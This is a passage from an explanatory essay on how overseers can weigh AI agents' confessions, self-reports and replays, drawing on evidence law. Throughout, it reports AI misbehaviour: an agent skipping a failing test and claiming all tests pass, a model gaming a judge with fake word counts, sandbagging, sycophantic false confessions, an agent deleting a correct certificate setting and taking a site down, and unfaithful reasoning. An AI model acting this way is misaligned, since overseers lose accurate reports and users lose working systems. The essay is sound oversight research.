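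OpenAI tested the idea with a judge that was bad at counting. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge accepted this. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet the model became more honest in them during training, until it admitted nearly every failure.

The tip-line argument is weaker for denials. A judge can check "I faked the word counts" by looking at one sentence, but to check "I did nothing wrong" it has to find every fault in the answer, which it was already bad at. So confession training gives a model good reason to report cheating it can point to, but less reason to report cheating a judge would never find.

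OpenAI's headline figure is that, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the chance that the model misbehaved and didn't confess was 4.4 percent. This appears to be a share of all answers, including those in which the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in only 10 percent of answers, 4.4 percent would mean that it hid nearly half of its misbehavior. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, reports that in 11 of 12 evaluations the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. It also gives a breakdown for five tests of whether the model made up facts:

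| What the model did | Confessed | Didn't confess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made something up | 39.2% of answers | 2.9% |
| Made nothing up | 11% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to about 95 percent. When the model made something up, it failed to confess about 7 percent of the time. When it hadn't, it confessed anyway about 21 percent of the time, and more than a fifth of all its confessions were false. A confession multiplies the odds that the model made something up by about 4.5, while the lack of one divides them by about 11, so the lack of a confession is the stronger evidence here. In the invented case used earlier to calculate the value of an admission, admissions were worth much more than denials. An overseer therefore needs to know how a model was trained before deciding which of its answers to take seriously.

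Training didn't improve every kind of confession. On a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly, the trained model appeared to confess less fully than before. Barak and colleagues read these cases and found that most were borderline. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models.

The separate reward is supposed to protect the model's ordinary work, but the same model produces both the work and the report on it, so training one could change the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training a small add-on to produce the honest report. The add-on is switched off during the main task, so training it can't change how the model does that task.

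### Errors the model doesn't know about

According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realized it had made a mistake. This makes deliberate lying less of a worry, but it doesn't help a developer whose customers are paying twice because of an error the agent never noticed.

Coding agents often miss their own errors. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents extend the same software in stages, with hidden tests at each stage. After a stage that had failed its hidden tests, the agents did not notice the earlier error 94.9 percent of the time. When an agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the hidden tests also passed only 52.7 percent of the time, and this fell to 24.5 percent after a failed stage. Even an honest agent that reported success because its own tests passed would therefore be wrong about three times in four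 after a failed stage.

So a confession that reports no problems covers only what the model could have known. Without the refund test in the payment case, the agent could have broken refunds and honestly confessed to nothing, and the developer would have learned nothing from the confession. A confession is also limited to the questions someone thought to ask, and Barak and colleagues accept that its fixed format could miss problems nobody anticipated.

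### Confessions to things that never happened

The Supreme Court's worry about suspects under strain has a fairly close equivalent in agents. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, gave agents correct, finished work and then had someone blame that work for a later problem. The agents couldn't access the facts that would have cleared the work, so they should have kept it and asked for evidence. In one task, a manager blames a correct security certificate for a fault on a website. The agent finds no replacement and recognizes that deleting the certificate's setting would disable secure connections, but it deletes the setting anyway and takes the site down.

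The worst of the 14 models damaged correct work in 60 percent of runs. Stronger models often did so even after finding the evidence that supported their work. Mao and colleagues suppressed false confessions with a simple rule about evidence, which suggests that the problem lies partly in the instructions models are given.

Models vary a great deal in how readily they give in to a user. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) includes coding tasks in which a user insists on something that the project's own documentation contradicts. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash each went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction in all six of their replies, while Claude Code and Kimi K3 each did so in none of six. If a developer tells a model like Codex or Gemini 3.5 Flash that it must have skipped a test, the model's agreement is very weak evidence that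 it did.

Models also confess without any accusation. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked models about habits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four of these habits when answering 17.5 to 20 percent of the relevant questions, and two Qwen models did so for 0 to 2.5 percent. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a model with no hidden goal that produced a specific, alarming confession, whose details came largely from the question. Detail makes a human confession more convincing because an innocent person often wouldn't know it, but a language model can supply plausible detail about almost anything.

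Many admissions hold up in ordinary coding work, where records exist. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that coding agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. They compared each claim with the agent's records and could identify what was wrong in 339, but the records couldn't settle the other 56. The sample doesn't give a rate of false confessions, because earlier researchers had selected these conversations as containing inaccurate reports. But checking admissions against records is the method *Opper* requires, and it suits agents better than Rule 804(b)(3) does, since it works without knowing how much an admission hurt the agent's interests.

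### Whether stated reasoning matches what drove an answer

In the payment case, the agent's logged reasoning might read, "The refund test is blocking me, so I'll skip it." The model composed this text too, so it may not be a reliable record of the agent's motive.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition quoted in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). An explanation can be unfaithful because it includes reasons that played no part or leaves out one that did. It can also be faithful but wrong, if it correctly describes a bad argument that the model used.

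A common way to test whether a model explains its answers faithfully is to plant a hint. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is C". If the model switches to C only when the remark is present, the remark influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention the remark. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, mentioned the hints it had used only about a quarter of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't depend on that part of the text. The paper also describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but the comparison used only one type of hint.

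These experiments use short questions with a planted influence. An agent's run has hundreds of possible influences, and nobody knows in advance which one mattered. *The Agent Knew* tested something closer to the developer's problem, which is whether the justifications given by customer-service agents are true. It examined 894 changes that four older models made to customer records. The agent told the customer something false that made the change look permitted, such as that they had booked within the past 24 hours, before 26 percent of the 227 changes that broke company policy. It never did so before the 667 permitted changes. An overseer should therefore check the facts an agent gives to justify an action, because the false ones in this study all came with violations.

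Confessions don't solve this problem. Barak and colleagues found that a monitor was often worse at detecting whether a hint or bias had influenced a model's answer when it was given the model's confessions instead of its reasoning. They caution that these tests didn't suit confessions, which are about broken rules. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) instead compare a model's written reasoning with its internal computation at each step. If this works on large agents, overseers could check the reasoning against something other than the agent's own words.

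### Whether models can report their own internal states

Some evidence suggests that a model's words can depend on what is happening inside it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Lindsey, uses a method called concept injection. Researchers find the pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, add it to the model's activity while it reads an unrelated prompt, and ask whether it notices an injected thought. They know the right answer because they planted the concept. The best models noticed it about 20 percent of the time, with almost no false alarms.

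An accurate answer isn't enough to count as introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out Lindsey's four requirements:

- The report describes the internal state correctly.
- Changing the state would change the report.
- The model doesn't work out the answer by noticing something odd in its own earlier output.
- The report draws on a representation of the state itself, instead of the state simply leaking into words.

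The third requirement matters because an injected concept can make a model write strange text, and the model could then detect the injection by reading that text, as anyone else could. *Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids this by fixing the text of the first turn, injecting the concept while the model processes it, and removing the injection before asking the model about it. The text is the same with and without the injection, so any success above chance must come from hidden states. The paper claims only that models can sometimes report this kind of interference, not that they have a general ability to observe themselves. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), other researchers have reproduced the basic effect in openly available models.

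This is a useful existence proof, but it falls far short of what the developer needs. A planted concept is one known state that researchers made unusually strong. The reason for skipping a test may not be a single state, and a method that misses four in five planted concepts would be a poor way to identify it.

Models are bad at describing their own habits. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve model configurations behaved in nine sets of tests, including tests of lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked each model how often it would do these things in various situations. The predictions had almost no relationship to the models' actual behavior, with a correlation of 0.04.

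Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But it was 0.28 when the same models answered for "capable AI agents in general", and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better (0.35) than its own answers did. The models' answers seem to reflect roughly how AI systems behave, but not how each model differs from the others. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering. So if the shop asks its agent, "Would you ever skip a failing test?", it mostly gets a general opinion about AI, with some bias in the agent's favor. Counting skipped tests in past runs would be far better evidence.

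### Šekrst's two conditions

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, the philosopher Kristina Šekrst (2026) sets two conditions for treating a machine's statement about its inner states as evidence of those states. The statement must be about the system that produces it, and the state it reports must have helped cause the statement. In her example of the second condition, a person's statement that it is raining is evidence partly because the rain led them to say so. A recording of the same words is not evidence of today's weather, because today's weather did not help cause it.

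To see where models' statements about themselves come from, she studied Pythia and OLMo 2, two model families whose developers have released intermediate versions. Pythia learned from text collected before chatbot transcripts were common. Of 42,500 samples from one Pythia model, only 62 contained a first-person claim to be an AI, and on inspection all 62 were accidental. The basic OLMo model made such claims more often, but 74 percent of them came when the prompt asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. It had learned to write about machines that talk about themselves, so its "I" usually referred to a character, and neither model meets the first condition.

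The familiar denial arrives later. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in Pythia's training text of about 383 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text). It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in the web text she used for OLMo, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues that later taught OLMo to act as an assistant. After that training, OLMo's answer depended on how she asked:

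| Prompt | Result in 25 samples |
| --- | --- |
| "Are you conscious?" | 23 denials, 2 assertions |
| The same question, with a one-word answer and no hedging | 15 denials, 9 assertions |
| An instruction to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly | 6 denials, 19 assertions |
| A request for a diary entry as itself | 24 describe a human day |

Šekrst argues that training completely explains the form of these answers and that nobody has shown a link to the state they describe, so the second condition is not met. She doesn't claim to have proved that no internal state contributes to them. A trained denial of consciousness is no better as evidence than a trained assertion of it, although people who would dismiss the assertion often quote the denial. She would exclude both instead of giving them a little weight, because they look like first-person reports and mislead readers.

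Her models have between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than current commercial agents, and she says her data doesn't settle anything about larger models. Lindsey's results, which she accepts as an example, suggest that some larger models sometimes meet part of her standard. The symmetry doesn't depend on size, though. If developers have trained an agent to say "I never intend to deceive users", the sentence is evidence about its training, and an overseer needs some other reason to think it describes the agent's intentions.

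The conditions are also useful for statements about conduct, where they are much easier to test. An agent that says "I ran the tests" may be repeating a line from a subagent or from a summary of an earlier session, in which case "I" refers to the wrong run. To test for causation, the developer could copy the payment run, remove every trace of the skip and ask the copy whether it skipped any tests. If the copy says no, the original admission depended on the skip, but if it still says yes, the admission was no evidence of one.

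### What the developer can check

The agent's reply about the refund test contains statements that need quite different treatment.

| Statement | Kind of claim | What she can check it against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I marked the refund test as skipped" | Outward act | The changed lines at the code host |
| "It fails at random" | Fact offered as an excuse | Repeated runs of the test on the old and new code |
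| "I thought skipping it was allowed" | Belief or motive | No record directly |

She barely needs the first statement once she has opened the changed lines, but without it she might not have looked at them. The second statement is about the test, not the agent, so repeated runs can settle it whether or not the agent is honest. Even if it is true, it doesn't show that the agent skipped the test for that reason.

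The third statement resembles Opper's claim that the money was a loan. The developer has to infer whether it is true from the agent's conduct, and some of that conduct counts against the agent. The agent tried twice to fix the test, which it had little reason to do if it thought the failures were random. It also reported "all tests pass" without mentioning the skip, which it had no reason to leave out if it believed that skipping was allowed. Neither point is conclusive, because the agent may have concluded that the failures were random only after the second edit, and its training may favor short, cheerful summaries.

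If the harness kept the full text of the run, she can also restart the agent from just after the second failed edit, 20 times with the original instructions and 20 times with the rule about approvals added. If it skips the test 14 times with the original instructions and only once with the rule, not knowing the rule is a plausible explanation. If it still skips the test 13 times with the rule added, the explanation is a poor one. She would also learn whether adding the rule to the agent's instructions would be enough to prevent the next skip, though not what happened inside the original run.

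## Whether questioning an agent can replace cross-examination

A lawyer cross-examines a railroad engineer months after the crash, when the engineer has forgotten part of it and has probably talked to the railroad's lawyers. He also hears each question with the earlier ones in mind. The developer in the payment case can restart her agent from the moment after its second failed edit, and question it from there, as often as she likes. Whether this is an adequate substitute for cross-examination depends on what cross-examination is good at finding.

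### What cross-examination exposes

Cross-examiners ask for details around the event, such as where the witness was standing, because a witness who has forgotten the event or invented his account often struggles to supply them. They press him while jurors watch his face, and they read out earlier statements that conflict with his testimony. The witness knows he can go to prison for lying under oath, and each question gives him another answer to keep consistent with the rest.

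These methods suit a person with a single memory and something to lose, and they work best at exposing lies. In her 2023 essay, Roth traces the law's narrow focus on cross-examination to the mid-nineteenth century, when cross-examination became a lawyer's skill and insincerity came to be seen as the main danger in testimony. Earlier evidence law had other ways of testing assertions. She thinks a right to scrutinize machine-generated proof might have been easier to argue for in 1823 than in 2023, because today's rules offer few ways to test a source whose flaws cross-examination can't expose.

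Some human witnesses present the same difficulty. In *Beyond Cross-Examination*, Roth gives the example of an eyewitness who sincerely picks the wrong man from a set of photographs. Dramatic questioning probably won't shake him, and jurors would learn more from a video of how the police showed him the photographs. A laboratory chemist who routinely certifies samples won't remember any one of them, so her maintenance and contamination logs may be more useful than her answers. Discovery is the process by which parties get information from each other, and Roth describes cross-examination as one form of it that happens to take place live in the courtroom. This view is helpful to an overseer because discovery can take other forms.

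### Roth's safeguards for machines

In *Machine Testimony*, Roth gives examples of how a machine can mislead. Its makers can design it to, as with a telemarketing robot programmed to insist that it was a real person. A machine can also learn to mislead without being programmed to. In one experiment, robots competing for food learned to suppress information that would have shown the others where it was.

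A machine can also be inarticulate, meaning that its output misleads people even though its calculation is sound. A thermometer in front of an air-conditioning duct correctly measures the air around it, but misleads anyone who takes the reading for the temperature of the room. An eyewitness who is "damn sure" may mean 80 percent sure, while jurors take it to mean 99 percent. If an agent writes "this should fix the double charges", the developer may likewise misread how much confidence "should" expresses.

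Finally, a machine can analyze data incorrectly. After a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck trailer, the company suspected that the radar had detected the trailer but discounted it, because the software ignored certain structures to avoid braking unnecessarily.

Roth doesn't want a hearsay-style ban on risky machines. She would rather give jurors the context they need to judge the output, and most of her proposals need no witness:

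- testing the software to industry standards before anyone relies on it
- giving the other side access, so that it can enter different assumptions and see what changes
- disclosing the machine's earlier outputs
- letting the other side attack the machine's credibility at trial, including with evidence that the people who built it were biased
- requiring corroboration for the riskiest machines

The first proposal can reveal a lot. An expert who reviewed the source code of a breath-alcohol machine in New Jersey found 19,500 errors, nine of which he thought could affect a reading. The courts didn't throw out the results, because the expert couldn't say with reasonable certainty that any reading had been wrong. But the state's supreme court ordered changes to the program.

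Disclosure of earlier outputs deserves more attention from overseers than it gets. US prosecutors must hand over certain earlier statements by their witnesses. Roth would extend this duty to machine output, so a party who ran a DNA program several times under different settings would have to disclose every result. But at least two federal appeals courts have declined to treat computer output as a statement for this purpose.

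Agents make selective disclosure very easy because running one again takes little effort. Suppose an agent properly fixes a type of bug in 30 percent of its attempts. A developer who runs it ten times has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one successful run to show an auditor (0.7 to the tenth power is about 0.03). If she sends only the log of that run, it may be complete, unaltered and true, but the auditor would still get a badly wrong idea of how reliable the agent is. The auditor should ask how many runs there were and see all of them.

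### Which test suits which part of an agent

At an assault trial in Pennsylvania in 2019, prosecutors used a report from ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection program, to show that Angelo Weeden had fired a gun twice. He argued on appeal that he had no chance to confront the report. The court answered that nobody could question the report's source, because a computer had produced it without a human author.

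Welton (2024), in *Meaningful Machine Confrontation*, thinks the court gave up too early. It could have let Weeden see ShotSpotter's error rates or call its programmers. One Massachusetts police station had reported that ShotSpotter worked less than half the time, and Welton writes that ShotSpotter employees routinely changed results when the police asked.

Welton also criticizes reformers who propose the same remedy for every machine. Source code might have been of little use to Weeden, because ShotSpotter had learned from data how to classify sounds instead of following rules written by a programmer. Error rates would probably have served him better. By contrast, access to the code may have been just what a defendant needed to find an error in PopStats, a program that calculates statistics for DNA matches. The error dated from 1999, and the FBI discovered it only in 2015.

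An agent combines both kinds of machine, so an overseer needs several tests at once.

| Part of the system | Most useful test | What it could reveal in the payment case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harness | Reading its source code | Whether it shortens long test output before the model receives it |
| Model | Error rates and altered inputs | How often it reports success after skipping a test |
| Build server | Feeding it runs with known results | That it returns zero when a test was skipped |
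| Prompt and permissions | Asking the person who set them | Why the agent could edit the test files at all |

A developer who publishes the harness's code discloses the part of the system that is easiest to check. The code contains no rule about when to skip a test, just as ShotSpotter's code probably contained no readable rule about what a gunshot sounds like.

### Questioning copies of an agent

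The model behind an agent usually carries nothing from one call to the next except the text that the harness sends it. If the developer gives the same version of the model the same text, the copy starts with exactly the information about the run that the original had, whereas a court cannot return a witness to the time of the events.

This lets her do two things that a lawyer cannot do with a witness. She can put each question to a separate copy, so that no question influences the answer to the next, and she can change one fact while keeping everything else the same. Suppose she prepares two versions of the payment run, the real one and one with the skip replaced by a pass throughout. She then puts each of three questions to 50 fresh copies of each version. The results here are invented.

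| Question | Copies that report a skip, when there was one | Copies that report a skip, when there wasn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Which tests did not run?" | 46 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| "You skipped a test, didn't you?" | 50 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| "Every test ran, didn't it?" | 21 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

An admission multiplies the odds of a skip by 46 when the question is neutral, but by only 1.3 when it is accusing, because the copies mostly agree with whoever is asking. An admission in answer to the reassuring question is excellent evidence, but more than half of the copies that could see the skip went along with the questioner and denied it.

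Federal courts ordinarily allow leading questions on cross-examination but restrict them when a lawyer questions her own witness. The usual explanation is that a friendly witness will go along with the answer a question suggests, while a hostile one will resist it. Agents tend to behave like friendly witnesses no matter who is asking, so overseers should generally avoid leading questions.

In a 2025 study, Aaron Fanous and colleagues at Stanford University measured how often three commercial models changed their answers to mathematical and medical questions when faced with a rebuttal. The models changed their answers to suit the rebuttal in 58 percent of cases. They moved from a wrong answer to a right one in 44 percent of all cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 15 percent. Once a model had given in, it kept to its new position under further pressure 79 percent of the time. So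 pressing a model exposes mistakes, but mainly when the questioner already knows the right answer. Those models are now old, and newer ones differ a lot in how readily they give in, as the earlier comparison of coding agents showed.

### What a replay leaves out

A copy of the agent has information about the run only if someone kept the text. If the developer opens a new session and asks, "Did you skip any tests this afternoon?", the model has no record of the run, and a confident answer is a guess. Partial text is more dangerous because the answer may sound well informed. Some model providers don't release the model's full reasoning, and some harnesses drop reasoning from earlier steps, so a copy restored from the log may lack the passage in which the original decided to skip the test.

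Continuing a run, unlike asking about it, also requires the agent's environment. The harness can give a copy of the agent the recorded output of each command as long as the copy issues the same commands. Once the copy does something new, there is no recorded output to return, and the developer needs a working version of the code and build server as they were that afternoon. She can have that for a coding task if she saved them, but she can't recreate the environment of an agent that spent the afternoon emailing customers.

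Even then, the copy may not repeat the original's words. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The output can still vary with the random choice turned off. In September 2025, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman under that setting, and got 80 different answers, identical only for the first 102 tokens. They differed because servers process requests in batches, and the batch size slightly changes how the arithmetic rounds. When he rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were the same. Exact replay is therefore possible, but whoever runs the model has to set it up beforehand.

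The model may also be gone, because companies retire old versions, sometimes within a year or two. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes a later replay possible but doesn't give an outside auditor the right to run it. An auditor who expects to question an agent about a harm that surfaces two years later should get that access written into a contract now.

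Replaying a run shows how often the model does something from a given starting point and which changes to the text alter that rate. Even a replay that reproduces the behavior doesn't explain why the model acted that way in the original run, which was a single draw.

The remaining option, for those with access to the model's weights, is to look inside it. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, trained a simple detector on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B. When set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive ones in their tests, which included a scenario about concealing insider trading. They still judged it too weak to be a robust defense. Such a detector is comparable to the polygraph, which people distrusted partly because, as Roth recounts, nobody could follow how it produced its results.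 But an overseer can at least test a detector like Apollo's on thousands of cases in which the truth is known.

### When two answers disagree

If a witness says on Monday that the signal was red and on Friday that it was green, at least one statement is false. Jurors may reasonably doubt the rest of what he says, because both statements came from the same man's memory of the same signal. When two copies of an agent disagree, at least one answer is also false, but the disagreement supports a different inference about the source, which is that the text the model is working from doesn't determine its answer to that question.

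How much disagreement among the copies matters depends on how their answers are divided. If 97 of 100 copies report that the agent skipped the test and three deny it, the three denials barely weaken the other answers. If the copies are asked why the agent skipped the test, and a third blame random failures, a third a deadline and a third a misunderstanding of the rules, the developer shouldn't believe any of these reasons on the copies' word. The same model can be reliable about whether the test was skipped and useless about why, so disagreement on a question should reduce trust in that answer more than trust in the model as a witness.

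Agreement among copies of a model is weaker evidence than agreement among people. Detectives separate suspects so that they can't coordinate, which makes matching accounts more credible. Copies of a model may all repeat the same falsehood without coordinating, because they had the same training.

Take the invented agent from earlier, which breaks a rule in 2 percent of runs and, when asked, denies it in 99 percent of clean runs and 60 percent of violating ones. Suppose five copies from the same run all deny a violation. There are two ways the 60 percent could arise:

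| How denials arise in violating runs | Probability of a violation after five denials |
| --- | --- |
| Each copy has a 60 percent chance of denying, independently of the others | 0.17% |
| In 60 percent of these runs every copy denies, and in the rest every copy admits | 1.2% |

In the second case, the last four denials add no evidence, and further denials wouldn't either. The table assumes that clean runs follow the same pattern. The overseer can find out which case is closer to the truth by repeatedly questioning copies of the agent about runs in which an independent record shows a violation.

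A contradiction within one run is much more like a witness telling two stories. Suppose the agent had written "refund test still failing" in its notes, repaired nothing, and then reported "all tests pass" with the note still in its working text. Courts would call the note a prior inconsistent statement. For decades, federal courts let lawyers use most such statements only to attack a witness's credibility. Jurors could conclude that the witness was unreliable, but they weren't supposed to treat the earlier statement as proof of what had happened unless the witness had made it under oath in a formal proceeding.

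The U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 order removed that restriction for witnesses whom the other side can cross-examine about the statement. AAJ's *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(1)(A)* (2024), an information sheet for trial lawyers, had called the change a significant expansion. The order covers cases that begin after December 1, 2026, and pending cases where applying it is just and practicable.

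The new rule is better for overseers too. The developer should treat the note as evidence that the refund test was failing, not just as a reason to doubt the closing message, because the agent wrote the note closer to the event and not to win her approval. She can only partly meet the rule's condition, by restoring a copy of the agent with the full text and asking it which statement is right. The copy's reply is one more sample from the same model, so the test output is a better way to decide between the two statements.

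Disagreement between different systems is harder to attribute to chance. In a New York murder case, a program called TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match between the suspect, Oral Nicholas Hillary, and a DNA sample. A new district attorney then had the data analyzed with a second program, STRmix, which rated Hillary a likelier source of the DNA than a randomly chosen person, by a factor of 300,000. The judge excluded that result because the state laboratory hadn't done the required validation, and Hillary was acquitted in 2016. Roth suggests that courts could require a second machine to agree before such evidence counts, which would have ended this prosecution before trial. Overseers could use the same rule for serious accusations against an agent or its user, though two models that agree may both be making the same mistake.

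### Substitutes for the oath

Roth sees some value in questioning a machine in front of a jury, to clear up an ambiguity or press it on an inconsistency. She doesn't think an oath would add anything unless the machine had been programmed to show visible signs of lying, such as sweating. An overseer could tell an agent that it is under oath, but this only adds a line to the prompt. It might change the answers, and the overseer could measure whether it makes them more accurate, but that copy of the agent will face no penalty if it lies.

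The threat of punishment has to come from training, and the o3 experiment suggests that it can have an effect there. How often someone checks then matters as much as the size of the penalty. Suppose an agent that has failed a task earns nothing for saying so, one point for a false report of success that nobody detects, and minus four points for one that somebody does. If checks catch a share *p* of false reports, a false report earns on average

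(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 1 − 5*p*

This is positive whenever checks catch fewer than one false report in five, so training would favor false reports despite the heavy penalty. Because *p* is the share of falsehoods caught, it is only 0.1 if the grader opens every log but misses nine falsehoods in ten. Perjury law has a similar weakness, but a human witness may overestimate the risk of getting caught, whereas training favors whatever actually earns more reward.

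### Calling a person to answer

In *Human Confrontation*, Coleman (2026) argues that testing the machine can never be enough in a criminal trial. When prosecutors use a machine's statement in place of a human witness's testimony, he would require them to produce a live person to answer for it or lose the evidence. His main reason is dignity. He holds that a defendant has an interest in facing, in person, a human accuser who acknowledges him, and that disclosing the machine's code cannot satisfy that interest, even if the machine is never wrong.

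That interest matters when an agent's records are used against someone. Most of an overseer's work doesn't involve it, since nobody accuses a person when a refund test goes missing. But if the web shop dismissed an employee because an agent reported that she had deleted customer data, she could fairly demand that a manager defend the finding to her in person, and the manager shouldn't be able to reply that the system flagged it.

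Coleman calls the person who must appear a proximate witness and lists four considerations for choosing one: involvement, knowledge, representativeness and responsibility. In the payment case, these point to different people. The developer was involved because she assigned the task. An engineer at the company that makes the harness knows how it handles test output. The shop's head of engineering is responsible for what it releases. Coleman allows for more than one witness, and an auditor would probably need at least two.

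The people who ran the agent can answer questions that no copy of it can. They know who let the agent edit test files, how many runs they discarded, and whether anyone read the changed lines before the release. They can also lose their jobs or be sued for answering falsely, which gives them some of the incentive to tell the truth that an oath gives a witness.

An agent's developers are poor witnesses to what it did, for the same reason as the technicians in *Washington*, who could only have referred to the printout. Roth warns that a human expert who repeats a machine's conclusions can create a "veneer of scrutiny" while the machine goes untested. This is roughly what happened at Seema Misra's trial, where a Fujitsu engineer appeared in person and vouched for Horizon. An auditor who has to choose should therefore take access to the model when the dispute is about the agent's behavior, and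 an interview with its developer when it is about permissions, missing runs or who approved the release.

He shouldn't often have to choose, and Coleman mentions a stricter version of his rule that requires both the human and the machine. Coleman also expects that a clear duty to produce a witness would change how organizations design their systems. If the head of engineering knew she would have to answer personally for every disabled test, she would probably want the agent to ask someone before disabling one.
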